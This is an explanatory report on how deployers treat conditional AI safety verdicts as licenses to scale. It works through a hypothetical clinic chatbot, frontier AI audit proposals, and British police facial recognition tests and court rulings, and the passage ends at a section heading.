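# When conditional safety verdicts become licenses for scaled AI deployment

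## What a conditional safety verdict says and what it leaves undecided

A conditional safety verdict is a finding that an AI system is acceptable only if stated conditions hold. Suppose a hospital group wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions between appointments, and an outside evaluator tests it for one clinic. The evaluator's report calls the chatbot "acceptable with mitigations," provided that a nurse reads every answer about medication before the patient does and that only adults use it. A year later, the group has installed the chatbot in two hundred clinics. Some of them treat children, and in most of them no nurse reads the chatbot's answers. The group's website still accurately describes the chatbot as independently evaluated.

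The evaluator reported on one clinic, and the hospital group drew its own conclusion about the other 199, without anyone having to lie. Police forces, governments, drug companies, robotaxi operators and AI developers have all received conditional rulings or approvals, and what they did next can show whether real deployers behave like the hospital group.

In this report, the issuer is whoever gives the verdict. Here it is the evaluator, but it can also be an auditor, a regulator, a court or a developer's own safety body. The deployer is the company or agency that puts the system into use and decides how widely, in this case the hospital group. A mitigation is a measure meant to lower a risk, such as the nurse's check, and the finding of acceptability may depend on it. A verdict's scope is the version, use, setting, users, volume and period it covers. Scale is how much a system is used, measured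 by the number of people affected, uses, places or kinds of task.

### The full form of a verdict

"Acceptable with mitigations" is an abbreviation. Written out, a verdict has eight terms:

> Version v of system S, when used for u at scale n with mitigations M, carries risk no higher than r, based on evidence E gathered up to date t.

Each term can drop out on the way from the report to the boardroom, and each loss produces its own misreading.

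| Term | In the clinic verdict | Misreading if the term drops out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S, system | The chatbot as connected to this clinic's records | The underlying language model is safe in any product |
| v, version | The release the evaluator tested | The next update inherits the finding |
| u, use | Answering adults' questions between appointments | It can also advise children, or sort emergencies |
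| n, scale | One clinic, 10,000 conversations a year | Two hundred clinics pose the same risk as one |
| M, mitigations | A nurse reads every answer about medication | The chatbot is safe on its own |
| r, risk | At most one serious error a year | "Acceptable" means harmless |
| E, evidence | 30,000 test conversations, no serious error | Serious errors do not happen |
| t, date | The month the testing ended | The finding is still current |

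Safety engineers have long written verdicts in a similar form. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment" (a definition quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to the most capable general-purpose systems. It divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. Most of the eight terms belong to scope, while r is an objective and E is evidence. The one-sentence form leaves out the argument, the reasons for thinking that E supports r. Someone checking a verdict needs that argument, but the eight terms are enough for someone who only wants to stay within the verdict's limits.

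The version and date matter more for AI than for a bridge because developers keep changing the product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. It recommends that each certification name the model version, safety configuration and deployment pathway it covers, and the changes that would call for a new review. After such a change, the certification should lapse or drop a level until the new review is done. The paper concedes that the field has not agreed on how large a change must be to call for one.

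Scale belongs on that list of changes. Buhl and colleagues give expanding access as an example of a change that a safety case should either include in its scope or exclude from it. Their sample case allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, and for a limited amount of further training. Beyond those limits, the developer must prepare a new case.

Whether growth can ever breach a verdict depends on the unit in which the issuer states r. In the sample case, risk becomes unacceptable at a probability of one in ten million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. That limit covers the whole deployment, so the risk from every new user counts toward it. If r is instead a rate, such as "one serious error in 10,000 conversations", it can stay true as a deployment grows from one clinic to two hundred, even though the number of injured patients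 rises two-hundredfold. A verdict that states r as a rate and gives no figure for n is therefore the easiest kind to expand a deployment under, since nothing in it becomes false.

Test evidence that supports a safety claim for a small deployment may not support it for a larger one. A chatbot that made a serious error once in 10,000 conversations would still have about a 5% chance of completing 30,000 test conversations without one. By the usual statistical standard, the clinic's evidence is therefore just about enough to support a claim of at most one serious error a year at one clinic. Across two hundred clinics, the same evidence is consistent with up to two hundred serious errors a year.

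### Finding, permission and decision

A finding is a statement of what the evidence shows, a permission is a legal power to proceed, and a decision to deploy is the deployer's own choice to go ahead. In the clinic case, the evaluator made a finding and the hospital group decided to deploy. Nobody gave permission, and the group treated the finding as permission.

In some industries, the regulator that judges safety also grants permission to operate. Buhl and colleagues point to nuclear power, petrochemical installations and railways, where a regulator must approve a safety case before it licenses an operator to build or run anything. Most audits of AI systems "produce reports, not licenses" (Saparning, 2026). Saparning's *AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes adding a licensing step, in which a system would receive a digitally signed certificate for one use in one jurisdiction, with an expiry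 date and a procedure for revoking it. The possible outcomes are approval, approval with conditions and denial, but the proposal's formal rule, which compares five scores with thresholds, returns only approval or denial. The rule therefore leaves open the judgment that every conditional verdict depends on, which is when a condition is strong enough to justify approving a system that would otherwise fail.

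According to Brundage and colleagues, private evaluators and auditors generally work under individually negotiated contracts with strict confidentiality terms, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An evaluator in that position can withdraw its finding or refuse the next job, but it cannot stop a release unless its contract allows it to.

The White House accord on frontier models that six companies signed on September 29, 2026 will add auditors without changing this. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. The committee is to ensure that the company fixes whatever the auditor finds. The accord creates no regulatory requirement, and President Trump described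 it to reporters as morally binding.

Governments also issue findings. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release when developers choose to share them. The US government had asked American developers not to share theirs, but dropped the request in October 2026, according to a newspaper report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

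The United States also has a review, under Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, but its status is less clear. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the procedure. Security agencies build a classified test of a model's hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before the first outside partners receive them. *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, from the law firm Alston & Bird, notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to require licenses or advance clearance. On paper, then, the review yields a finding, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system.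 The administration had finalized the detailed framework in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), but had not published it when Conner wrote in mid-October. Without the text, an outsider cannot tell what would happen to a developer that released a model over the government's objection.

Legislatures have mostly imposed duties without providing for permission to deploy. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, imposing binding duties on risk management, data, human oversight and monitoring after sale. Saparning objects that the Act's assessments are occasional, rely on documents,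 and don't produce a record that a particular system may run in a particular hospital for a particular task.

Of the bodies that issue conditional verdicts, courts and regulators whose approval the deployer legally needs are best able to enforce the conditions. A regulator can suspend its approval, and a court can order a party to stop, though only after somebody has brought a case. A developer's own safety body can hold back a release more quickly than any court, but only as long as the company's leadership lets it.

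### Prior and later conditions

A deployer must meet a prior condition before deployment starts or grows, but may meet a later condition after deployment has begun. For example, "install the nurse's review screen before any patient uses the chatbot" is a prior condition, and "report the error figures within six months" is a later one. The same requirement could often take either form, depending on its deadline.

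Whether a condition is due before or after launch matters when a deployer fails to comply. If the hospital group never installs the review screen, the chatbot never starts, and the issuer only has to withhold its agreement. But the chatbot keeps running if the group never sends the error figures, until somebody notices who is able and willing to stop it. Reviewers of safety cases assume that a system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise, and a condition due after launch reverses that assumption until it is met.

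Some conditions can only be checked after release, because nobody knows beforehand how patients will use a chatbot. Buhl and colleagues advise developers to keep measuring after release whether a safeguard works as often as the safety case assumed. An issuer can still make such a condition work partly like one set before release by requiring that it be met before the deployment expands. For example, the group may start with one clinic now and add ten more once the evaluator has accepted the first clinic's error figures. This is a staged limit, a cap on scale that rises only when the issuer has accepted stated evidence from the previous stage.

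The White House accord is a set of promises, not a verdict, but its timetable shows how loose a later obligation can be. The six companies agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the end of January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet every deadline and keep selling its models without having an audit result.

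### Why scale changes risk at a constant error rate

Suppose the chatbot makes one serious error per 10,000 conversations, and this rate is the same at every clinic and never changes. The expected number of serious errors is the rate multiplied by the number of conversations, so a clinic with 10,000 conversations a year can expect one a year, and two hundred such clinics can expect two hundred. (Working backward from r gives a cap on n.) One clinic has a better than one-in-three chance of a year with no serious error, but the group has practically no chance of one. The errors may also happen together, because a faulty update reaches every clinic on the same morning, whereas two hundred nurses make different mistakes on different days.

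An error rate is an average over the patients in the test, so it can change when new clinics bring different kinds of patients. Suppose the chatbot errs once in 10,000 conversations in English and once in 500 in other languages, and these rates stay the same as the group expands. If the first clinic's patients all wrote in English, the average there was one in 10,000. If a fifth of conversations at the new clinics are in other languages, the average there is about one in 2,000.

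Wider deployment also gives attackers more reason to misuse the chatbot. A prompt that makes it reveal someone else's medical record takes the same effort to find whether it works at one clinic or two hundred. An evaluator may have seen no attacks during a trial at one clinic only because a single clinic was not worth attacking.

Finally, a larger deployment is harder to reverse. By the end of the year the group has closed telephone lines, moved nurses to other work and signed a long contract. Removing the chatbot from one clinic would disrupt it for a week, but removing it from two hundred could leave patients with nobody to ask. Because the issuer knows this, its threat to withdraw approval loses force as the deployment grows, which weakens later conditions most.

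Expansion may still be right. If nurses on the telephone made more serious errors than the chatbot does, each new clinic would spare some patients harm that they would suffer if the chatbot stayed in one clinic. Buhl and colleagues observe that a wider scope benefits society as well as the developer, insofar as developers can assure safety across it.

### Four tests for reading a verdict as a license

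A deployer reads a safety verdict as a license when it takes the verdict as permission to deploy a system outside the verdict's scope or without meeting its conditions. The answers to four questions show whether a deployer has done this.

1. Did the deployer cite the verdict as a reason for expanding?
2. Did the expansion exceed the verdict's scope?
3. Were conditions unmet at the time?
4. Would the expansion have happened anyway?

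Showing that a deployer used a conditional verdict as a license requires evidence that it cited the verdict and either exceeded the scope or left a condition unmet. A citation alone proves little, since a deployer that keeps to the scope and meets the conditions is entitled to cite the verdict. A deployer that exceeds the scope and never mentions the verdict has ignored it, which is a different failing with different remedies. In the clinic case, the website's claim "independently evaluated" is suggestive, but a board minute recording that the evaluation cleared deployment in all two hundred clinics would be much stronger evidence.

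The question about scope can be answered only if the issuer wrote the scope down. If the evaluator's report had not specified n, use in two hundred clinics would not have exceeded any written limit.

The charge also differs from an older worry about "audit-washing," the use of weak audit criteria to misrepresent a system, because a deployer can read even a sound verdict as a license. The term "audit-washing" appears in *AI System Evaluations* (2024), a chapter of a report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, which had heard the concern from people commenting on its plans.

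The hardest thing to establish is whether the expansion would have happened without the verdict. Growth after a verdict does not show that the verdict caused it. Deployers tend to seek a verdict when they already mean to expand, so the plan to expand may explain both the verdict and the growth. Useful products also spread without anyone's approval, and falling prices can expand their use. Better evidence comes from contracts and budgets dated before the verdict, from growth rates before and after it, and from similar deployers that were refused a verdict or never sought one. If the hospital group had signed for two hundred clinics before the evaluator began work, the verdict did not cause the plan, though it may have reassured a doubtful board member or brought the opening date forward. A verdict can also limit deployment that still grows. If the group had planned four hundred clinics but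 stopped at two hundred because the report alarmed its insurers, the verdict would have held deployment back, even though a count of clinics before and after would show growth.

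## How to read a conditional verdict, using the British facial recognition tests

Judging whether a deployer has gone beyond a verdict requires knowing what the verdict covers, and working that out takes effort even when the issuer has been careful. In March 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, reported on the live facial recognition software of two police forces, London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) and South Wales Police. Such software compares faces passing a camera with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police are looking for, and alerts an operator to likely matches. The laboratory found the software equitable between ethnic groups at certain settings. The Met has since publicly cited the finding as evidence that its system is free of bias, which is more than the laboratory found.

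### Thresholds, watchlists and two kinds of error

The software compares each passing face with every photograph on the watchlist and scores how similar they are. If a score reaches a threshold set by the police, the operator gets an alert. The true match rate is the share of passes by people on the watchlist that set off a correct alert, so a rate of 89% means that the system misses about one in nine of those passes. The false alert rate is the share of passes by everybody else that set off an alert. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. Lengthening the watchlist raises the false alert rate, because each added photograph is another chance for a false match.

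False alerts are hard to count on a real street because nobody knows for certain who the passers-by are. For *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), the laboratory therefore recruited 405 volunteers from the police cadets and film-extras agencies. It sent them through the crowds at five police deployments in July and August 2022, four in central London and one in Cardiff. The volunteers walked past the cameras repeatedly, and a badge scan after each pass recorded who had gone by and when.

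The laboratory then replayed the video against its own watchlists. It counted true matches using a list that included the volunteers' photographs, and false alerts using a list of only "filler", about 178,000 custody photographs of other people. Because no volunteer was on the filler list, any alert on a volunteer had to be false. Each of three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and white) supplied roughly 30,000 photographs of men and 30,000 of women, and some people appeared more than once. The filler list was about twenty times as long as any the police had used. The laboratory chose that length because false alerts are rare, and a realistic list might have produced too few to analyze.

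Each rate in the results comes from about 4,000 passes.

| Threshold | True match rate | False alert rate, 178,000 photographs | Estimated false alert rate, 10,000 photographs | People with false alerts (Asian / Black / white) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.64 | 79% | none seen | below 1 in 25,000 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | below 1 in 25,000 | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | about 1 in 7,000 | 2 / 4 / 0 |
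| 0.60, accepting less clear faces | 89% | 0.30% | about 1 in 6,000 | 4 / 3 / 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | about 1 in 3,700 | 4 / 11 / 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | about 1 in 1,500 | 8 / 22 / 3 |

The report's headline figures, for a 10,000-photograph watchlist like the Met's, are a true match rate of 89% and a false alert for about 1 in 6,000 passers-by. The laboratory calculated the 1 in 6,000 rather than observing it directly. It recorded twelve false alerts in about 4,000 passes, or 0.3%, and divided that rate by 17.8 because the filler list was 17.8 times as long as the Met's. The same method gives about 1 in 60,000 for a list of 1,000 photographs, which is more typical of South Wales. This scaling is reasonable while false alerts stay rare, but both estimates depend on the same twelve false alerts.

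The figures in each row also apply only to that row's threshold. A force that runs the software at 0.64 can cite the absence of false alerts at that threshold, but it can't claim to catch 89% of wanted people, because the figure for 0.64 is 79%.

### What the verdict covers

Mansfield's verdict on false alerts is that, with the threshold set at 0.6 or higher, they are equitable across genders, ethnic groups and ages. Below 0.6, whether they are equitable depends on the settings of the deployment, including the size and composition of the watchlist and the number of people who walk past. The verdict on true matches is narrower. It applies at 0.6 and covers gender and ethnicity but leaves out age, because the software recognized 93% of the oldest quarter of volunteers and only 83% of the youngest. (Some of that gap may come from the test itself. The cadets all attended on the busiest day, when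 taller people were more likely to block the camera's view of them.)

The report then recommends a threshold of 0.6 or above "where operationally possible". A police force that finds 0.6 inconvenient can therefore decide on its own to use a lower threshold and still say it followed the recommendation.

The laboratory calls a system "equitable" if the difference between groups is zero, not statistically significant, or too small to matter in practice. At 0.64 the software passes because nobody had a false alert. At 0.6 the laboratory found a difference but judged it not significant. With a South Wales watchlist of 1,000 photographs, even 0.56 would probably pass because so few people would be affected, unless the crowd were somewhat larger than 32,000. The laboratory estimated the crowd on its busiest day in Oxford Street at 38,000. This remark about crowds, deep in the report's discussion,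 is the closest the verdict comes to a cap on scale, and a force could exceed it by choosing a busier street.

The test did not cover duller weather, older photographs or operator review of the alerts. All five days were bright, and the photographs of the volunteers were at most a day or two old. Because the verdict covers only the software, it cannot support a claim about how well officers catch the software's mistakes.

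### Why "not statistically significant" does not mean "no bias"

The Met kept using the system after the report, noting that the report had found no statistically significant bias at 0.6 or higher. A police summary of the results, *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, is worded more cautiously and refers only to "settings our algorithm can be operated at" without a significant difference. In August 2025, as the Met deployed cameras at the Notting Hill Carnival, the sociologist Pete Fussey, who had co-written an independent review of the force's early trials, objected that its claims went beyond the evidence. He said the conclusions rested on "just seven false matches", according to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*. The Met responded that the technology was reliable, had led to more than 1,000 arrests since the start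 of 2024, and had been wrong in only 1 in more than 33,000 "potential matches" that year. That error rate doesn't show whether some groups are misidentified more often than others, which was Fussey's concern.

Fussey's seven were people, who together set off twelve false alerts. Four were Asian, three were Black and none was white. The laboratory followed the convention of calling a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as lopsided less than 5% of the time. Suppose that a third of the test group had been white and that the software were equally likely to err on anybody. The probability that all seven people would come from the other two thirds would then be (2/3)⁷, or about 5.9%. That is just above the 5% threshold, so a laboratory could correctly report "no significant difference" about a result that ought to worry people.

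The real test group was 45% white, which makes the result harder to attribute to chance. The probability that all seven would come from the other 55% is 0.55⁷, or about 1.5%, which is below the usual cutoff for statistical significance. It is unclear how the laboratory reached the opposite conclusion, since Mansfield gives no probability for false alerts at 0.6 and names no test for them, though the report does name one for true matches (a version of the t-test, which compares averages). The 1.5% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from comparing white people with everyone else after seeing that no white person was affected. The laboratory also looked at gender, ethnicity and age at several thresholds, which made it more likely that some pattern would appear by chance.

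The verdict also calls false alerts equitable by age, even though all seven people were between 21 and 30, an age group that made about a quarter of the passes. By chance, all seven would fall in the same one of the four age groups only about once in 4,000 tries.

Seven people are also too few for a test to detect anything short of a very large bias. If even one of the seven had been white, the probability would have risen from 1.5% to about 10%, well above the threshold for significance. Suppose the software were three times as likely to produce a false alert for an Asian or Black person as for a white person. A test that found seven affected people would then include no white people only about 19% of the time. The rest of the time, about four times in five, the laboratory would report no significant difference between white people and everyone else.

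Other results in the report also suggest a racial imbalance. At a threshold of 0.56, 22 of the 33 people with false alerts were Black, an imbalance the laboratory found statistically significant. The laboratory also used still photographs to estimate false alert rates for each group, assuming a watchlist like the Met's. At 0.6, the estimated rate was about 1 in 4,300 for Black men, 1 in 4,600 for Asian men and 1 in 4,700 for Black women, but below 1 in 10,000 for white men, white women and Asian women. The data at 0.6 are too limited to prove bias, but they don't support the claim that there is none.

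Fussey had less support for his claim that the laboratory had not assessed false matches at 0.64, the setting the Met uses. The laboratory tested that setting and saw no false alerts. But a test without false alerts cannot show how they would be distributed once the police had scanned enough people for some to occur.

### From 1 in 6,000 to ten people a year

At a false alert rate of 1 in 6,000, a crowd of 38,000 would produce about six false alerts in a day, and three million passers-by would produce about 500. The Metropolitan Police counted only ten people falsely alerted on by its cameras between September 2024 and September 2025, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Officers did not stop four of them, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none. The Met's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025)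 attributes 962 arrests to that year's deployments.

Most of the gap comes from the threshold. The 1 in 6,000 rate applies at 0.6, but the Met runs its system at 0.64, where the laboratory could establish only that the rate was below about 1 in 25,000. For three million faces, that means anything from zero to 120 false alerts. Ten is well within that range, and it is better evidence of the Met's actual error rate than the laboratory's test could provide. Shorter watchlists would reduce the number of false alerts further. The Met's other figure, 1 in 33,000, is harder to interpret because it is unclear what "potential matches" counts. If it means faces scanned, the rate would produce about 90 false alerts in three million. If it means alerts, the system would have to have produced tens of thousands of them in a year.

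Eight of the ten people were Black. If 40% of the passers-by were Black, eight or more out of ten would occur by chance about 1% of the time, and if half were Black, about 5% of the time. Unless about half the passers-by were Black, the false alerts fell disproportionately on Black people. The software may not be the only cause. False matches mostly pair people of the same ethnicity, so a watchlist with many Black faces will produce more false alerts for Black passers-by even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. But the laboratory defined equity by outcomes, and the outcomes the Met recorded were not "broadly equivalent".

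The ten cases also show that a verdict may not hold as use grows. The laboratory test produced no false alerts at a threshold of 0.64, and therefore showed no inequity. A year of street use at the same threshold produced ten, which could be unevenly spread across groups. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live facial recognition, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office.

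### How police chiefs raised a threshold and lowered it again

The 2023 report also covered retrospective searches, in which an officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect and the software looks for similar faces in a store of custody photographs. NEC's software put the right person first every time, so the laboratory found no variation between groups. The police summary shortened this to "no demographic performance variation" for retrospective facial recognition. The result doesn't apply to the main national system, the Police National Database, though a reader of the summary could easily think it does. Forces search that database with a 2020 version of software from another company, Cognitec, as Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out. The database holds about 19 million custody photographs, and police run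 around 25,000 face searches of it a month.

When the laboratory tested the Cognitec software with photographs of the same volunteers, the results were much worse. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports how often searches returned somebody when the person pictured was not in the database. At a threshold of 0.80, this happened in 0.04% of searches using pictures of white people, 4.0% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people and 9.9% for Black women. At 0.90 there were no false matches for any group, and the software still found the right person in about 92% of the searches in which that person was in the database. The two companies score faces differently, so Cognitec's thresholds can't be compared with NEC's. False matches put the people whose custody photographs come up at risk, because the police may treat them as suspects.

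The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, had draft findings in March 2024. Police chiefs learned of the bias that September, and their national council ordered a higher threshold. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports from the council's documents that the change greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that returned possible matches fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the next month.

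At 25,000 searches a month, that fall would mean 3,500 searches with a possible match instead of 14,000. The forces counted every missing result as a loss, but the figures don't show how many of the missing matches were correct. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed all the false matches and only about seven in every hundred true ones. Either most of the results that disappeared in 2024 were false, and the police lost little, or blurred pictures from street cameras score so much lower than the laboratory's clear ones that the new threshold hid many real suspects. Checking a sample of the missing matches against solved cases would have helped to show which was true. The documents that Wilding and Boffey quote mention only the damage to "operational effectiveness", which is much the same reason that the phrase "where operationally possible" had allowed for live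 cameras.

Neither the Home Office nor the council would tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police were using in late 2025, but a reader can estimate it. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's report gives the chance of finding a true match at the police's setting as over 99%. In the laboratory's results, that rate is 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and reaches 99% only at 0.80. The police were therefore probably using 0.80 or lower, and at 0.75 the false match rate for Black women was already 38.5%. The *Summary* describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

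No outside body had to agree to the reversal. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, did not know about the bias until late November 2025. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls not having been told disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Ministers first heard of the problem in October 2024, the month of the reversal, according to *Police*, a written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026). The public did not learn of it until December 2025.

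By then the Home Office had replied that it took the findings seriously and had already acted. It said that trained officers review every possible match and that it had bought a replacement algorithm "which has no statistically significant bias". The spokesperson left out a condition in the Home Office's written summary, which says that the new algorithm "can be used at settings" without significant variation. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) shows why the condition matters. Between thresholds of 3,052 and 3,981, on Idemia's own scale, the software made no errors. At 7,727 it found 97.4% of Asian people but only 90.2% of Black women. The laboratory again used good photographs of the same volunteers, and warns that poorer pictures may require a different threshold. So the police could have reason to use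 a threshold outside the error-free range, much as they had reason to undo the change in 2024.

The Home Office planned to try the replacement operationally in early 2026. In November 2026, the police inspectorate found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of The Guardian's reporting. Either the replacement was not yet in use at the time of the inspection, or it had not fixed the problem.

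The inspectors also examined the human review, which the laboratory had left out of its tests. Some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead and needs further inquiries before an arrest. Others did not always make enough inquiries, and in a few cases officers relied too heavily on the match. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from database searches. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, said the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design". The government has since promised an independent watchdog for police use of such technology (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

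### Questions to ask of a verdict

Someone who has both the verdict and the deployer's claims about it can take these questions in order:

1. Did the issuer test the same product, in the same version and for the same use, as the one the deployer is running?
2. At which settings does the finding hold, and which settings does the deployer use?
3. Do all the figures the deployer quotes come from the same settings?
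4. How does the issuer define its word of approval, whether that is "equitable", "acceptable" or "safe"?
5. How many errors, affecting how many people, does the finding rest on, and how large a problem could so small a number have hidden?
6. How many people will the error rate affect in a year at the planned scale?
7. Which safeguards did the issuer leave untested, and has anyone checked them since?
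8. Who can loosen a condition, and who outside the deployer would find out?

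## What British police did after the facial recognition rulings

Courts in England and Wales have ruled three times on police use of live facial recognition. South Wales Police won in 2019 and lost on appeal in 2020, and the Met won in April 2026. Unlike the National Physical Laboratory, a court can stop a force from using its cameras, so these rulings are a better test of whether conditions restrain a deployer.

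### The two South Wales rulings

Between May 2017 and April 2019, South Wales Police trialled facial recognition cameras at about 50 public events. The force may have scanned 500,000 faces, comparing them with watchlists of 400 to 800 people. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras twice, once in a Cardiff shopping street and once outside an arms fair. He applied for judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body has acted within the law. According to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), both sides wanted guidance before the technology spread nationally.

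The High Court dismissed his claim in September 2019, finding that the existing law was clear enough and that the intrusion on privacy was proportionate. The lawyers' society SCL (2019) noted that the judgment dealt specifically with what the force had done so far in its pilot. *A U.K. Court May Have Made Police Use of Facial Recognition Easier* (Kahn, 2019) quotes the barrister Fiona Barton, who called the ruling a very important precedent but said it "should not be taken as a green light" for use in all circumstances, because it depended on the legal framework of one force. Her caution came from the winning side, since her chambers had represented the force and she later made submissions in the appeal for South Wales's elected police commissioner.

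Four months after the ruling, in January 2020, the Met moved from trials to full operation.

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal overturned the High Court's decision. The Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020) gives three reasons:

- **Discretion.** The force's policies left officers too free to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. One document allowed "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean anyone of interest to the police, and no document gave criteria for choosing a place.
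- **Data protection.** The force's assessment of the risks to people's data was deficient because it assumed that the scanning infringed nobody's right to privacy.
- **Equality.** Public bodies have a legal duty to consider how their policies affect different groups. The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, although the judges saw no clear evidence that it was.

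The force could repair all three defects with better documents and some inquiries, without scanning one face fewer.

Bridges lost on proportionality, the ground that mattered most for scale. The judges weighed the technology's potentially great benefits against its effect on him, which they considered minor. They added that this effect did not count for more because many other people experienced it too. Their finding therefore works like a limit on risk per person, which doesn't depend on how many people walk past the cameras.

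South Wales Police did not appeal. Zalnieriute's *Burning Bridges* opens with the force's statement that it would continue "when we have satisfied ourselves that we can meet the specific points" in the judgment. The force treated the court's points as conditions to meet before continuing, but it would decide for itself when it had met them. The court had granted a declaration, a formal statement of where the force had broken the law, and had said that designing new policies was not the court's job. The force was using its cameras in Cardiff again by the summer of 2022, when the National Physical Laboratory's volunteers walked past them, so any pause lasted two years at most.

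### The Met's new policy and the Thompson ruling

The Met was not a party to the Bridges case, and it used its 2020 policy until September 2024. On February 23, 2024, its software matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works with young people at risk of violence, with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers doubted the match but questioned Thompson, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints.

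*R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) records that the Met decided to review its policy three weeks after the stop. In May, Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, brought a claim against the Met. In June the Met accepted that parts of the policy were unclear and might seem more permissive than it intended. It raised the software's match threshold from 0.6 to 0.64 in July and published a new policy in September. The two sides then settled the original claim, with a payment to Thompson. As a result, no court decided whether the Met's first policy, which remained in force for four years after Bridges, had met the standard set in that judgment during those years.

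Carlo credits the lawsuit with changing the policy. The Met had ordered its review ten weeks before she and Thompson filed their claim, though the police stop of Thompson may have prompted the review.

The claimants then challenged the new policy. It allows the Met to use cameras at a hotspot for crime or missing persons, to protect national infrastructure or a public event under threat, or where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. A crime hotspot is an area 300 to 500 meters across where the crime rate, or its rate of increase, is in the top quarter for that police district. A senior officer must also judge each deployment proportionate, which under the policy becomes less likely as the number of people affected grows.

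On April 21, 2026, the High Court dismissed the claim. The judges had to decide whether the policy was clear enough to prevent officers from placing cameras arbitrarily, and they held that it was. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research hired by the claimants, first estimated that the hotspot rule could allow cameras in 85% of London. The Met objected that he had included back gardens and the Thames, so he considered only roads and paths and got 62%. The Met's own figure was 7.6%. The judges refused to admit his reports, partly because they saw "no inherent link between the area covered by a policy and its lawfulness". A clear policy can still allow cameras across a large area, so the judgment sets no limit on scale.

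The Met's policy fixed the vagueness that the Court of Appeal had condemned in Bridges, but it allows broader use than the judges expected. They thought police would often, perhaps always, choose a location because they had reason to believe that people on the watchlist would be there. Under the Met's policy, police can choose a location based on crime figures, and three of the five groups on a hotspot watchlist, including people wanted by the courts, need no connection with the place.

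Holgate and Farbey said they had not considered whether live facial recognition is a good idea. The claimants had not argued that its use was disproportionate or that the Met had breached its equality duty, and had only "faintly asserted" discrimination. The judges also declined to consider permanent cameras or a link to London's ordinary CCTV network because they said this would involve speculation. Fixed cameras had been scanning faces in Croydon, in south London, for three months by the time of the hearing in January 2026.

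The court also relied on a second-hand account of the laboratory's findings on bias. Nobody referred the judges to the text of the 2023 report. Lindsey Chiswick, the Met official responsible for the technology, described it as showing no statistically significant differences by gender or race. The claimants did not challenge her, so the High Court treated the finding about false alerts as undisputed evidence, although that finding rested on seven people.

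Commentators disagree about who made the case so narrow. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) attributes the unanswered questions to how the claimants framed their challenge. Bernard Keenan, a lecturer in human rights law interviewed in *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* (Ball, 2026), puts more of the responsibility on the judges, though he concedes that their approach is legally defensible. The judgment supports both views. The claimants chose not to argue proportionality, but they asked the court to consider fixed cameras, and it refused.

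The courts did not decide in any of the three rulings whether the Met's use of facial recognition at its present scale is proportionate. In 2020 the Court of Appeal weighed the benefits against the intrusion for a small trial, and nobody asked the High Court to weigh them in 2026.

### How far use has grown

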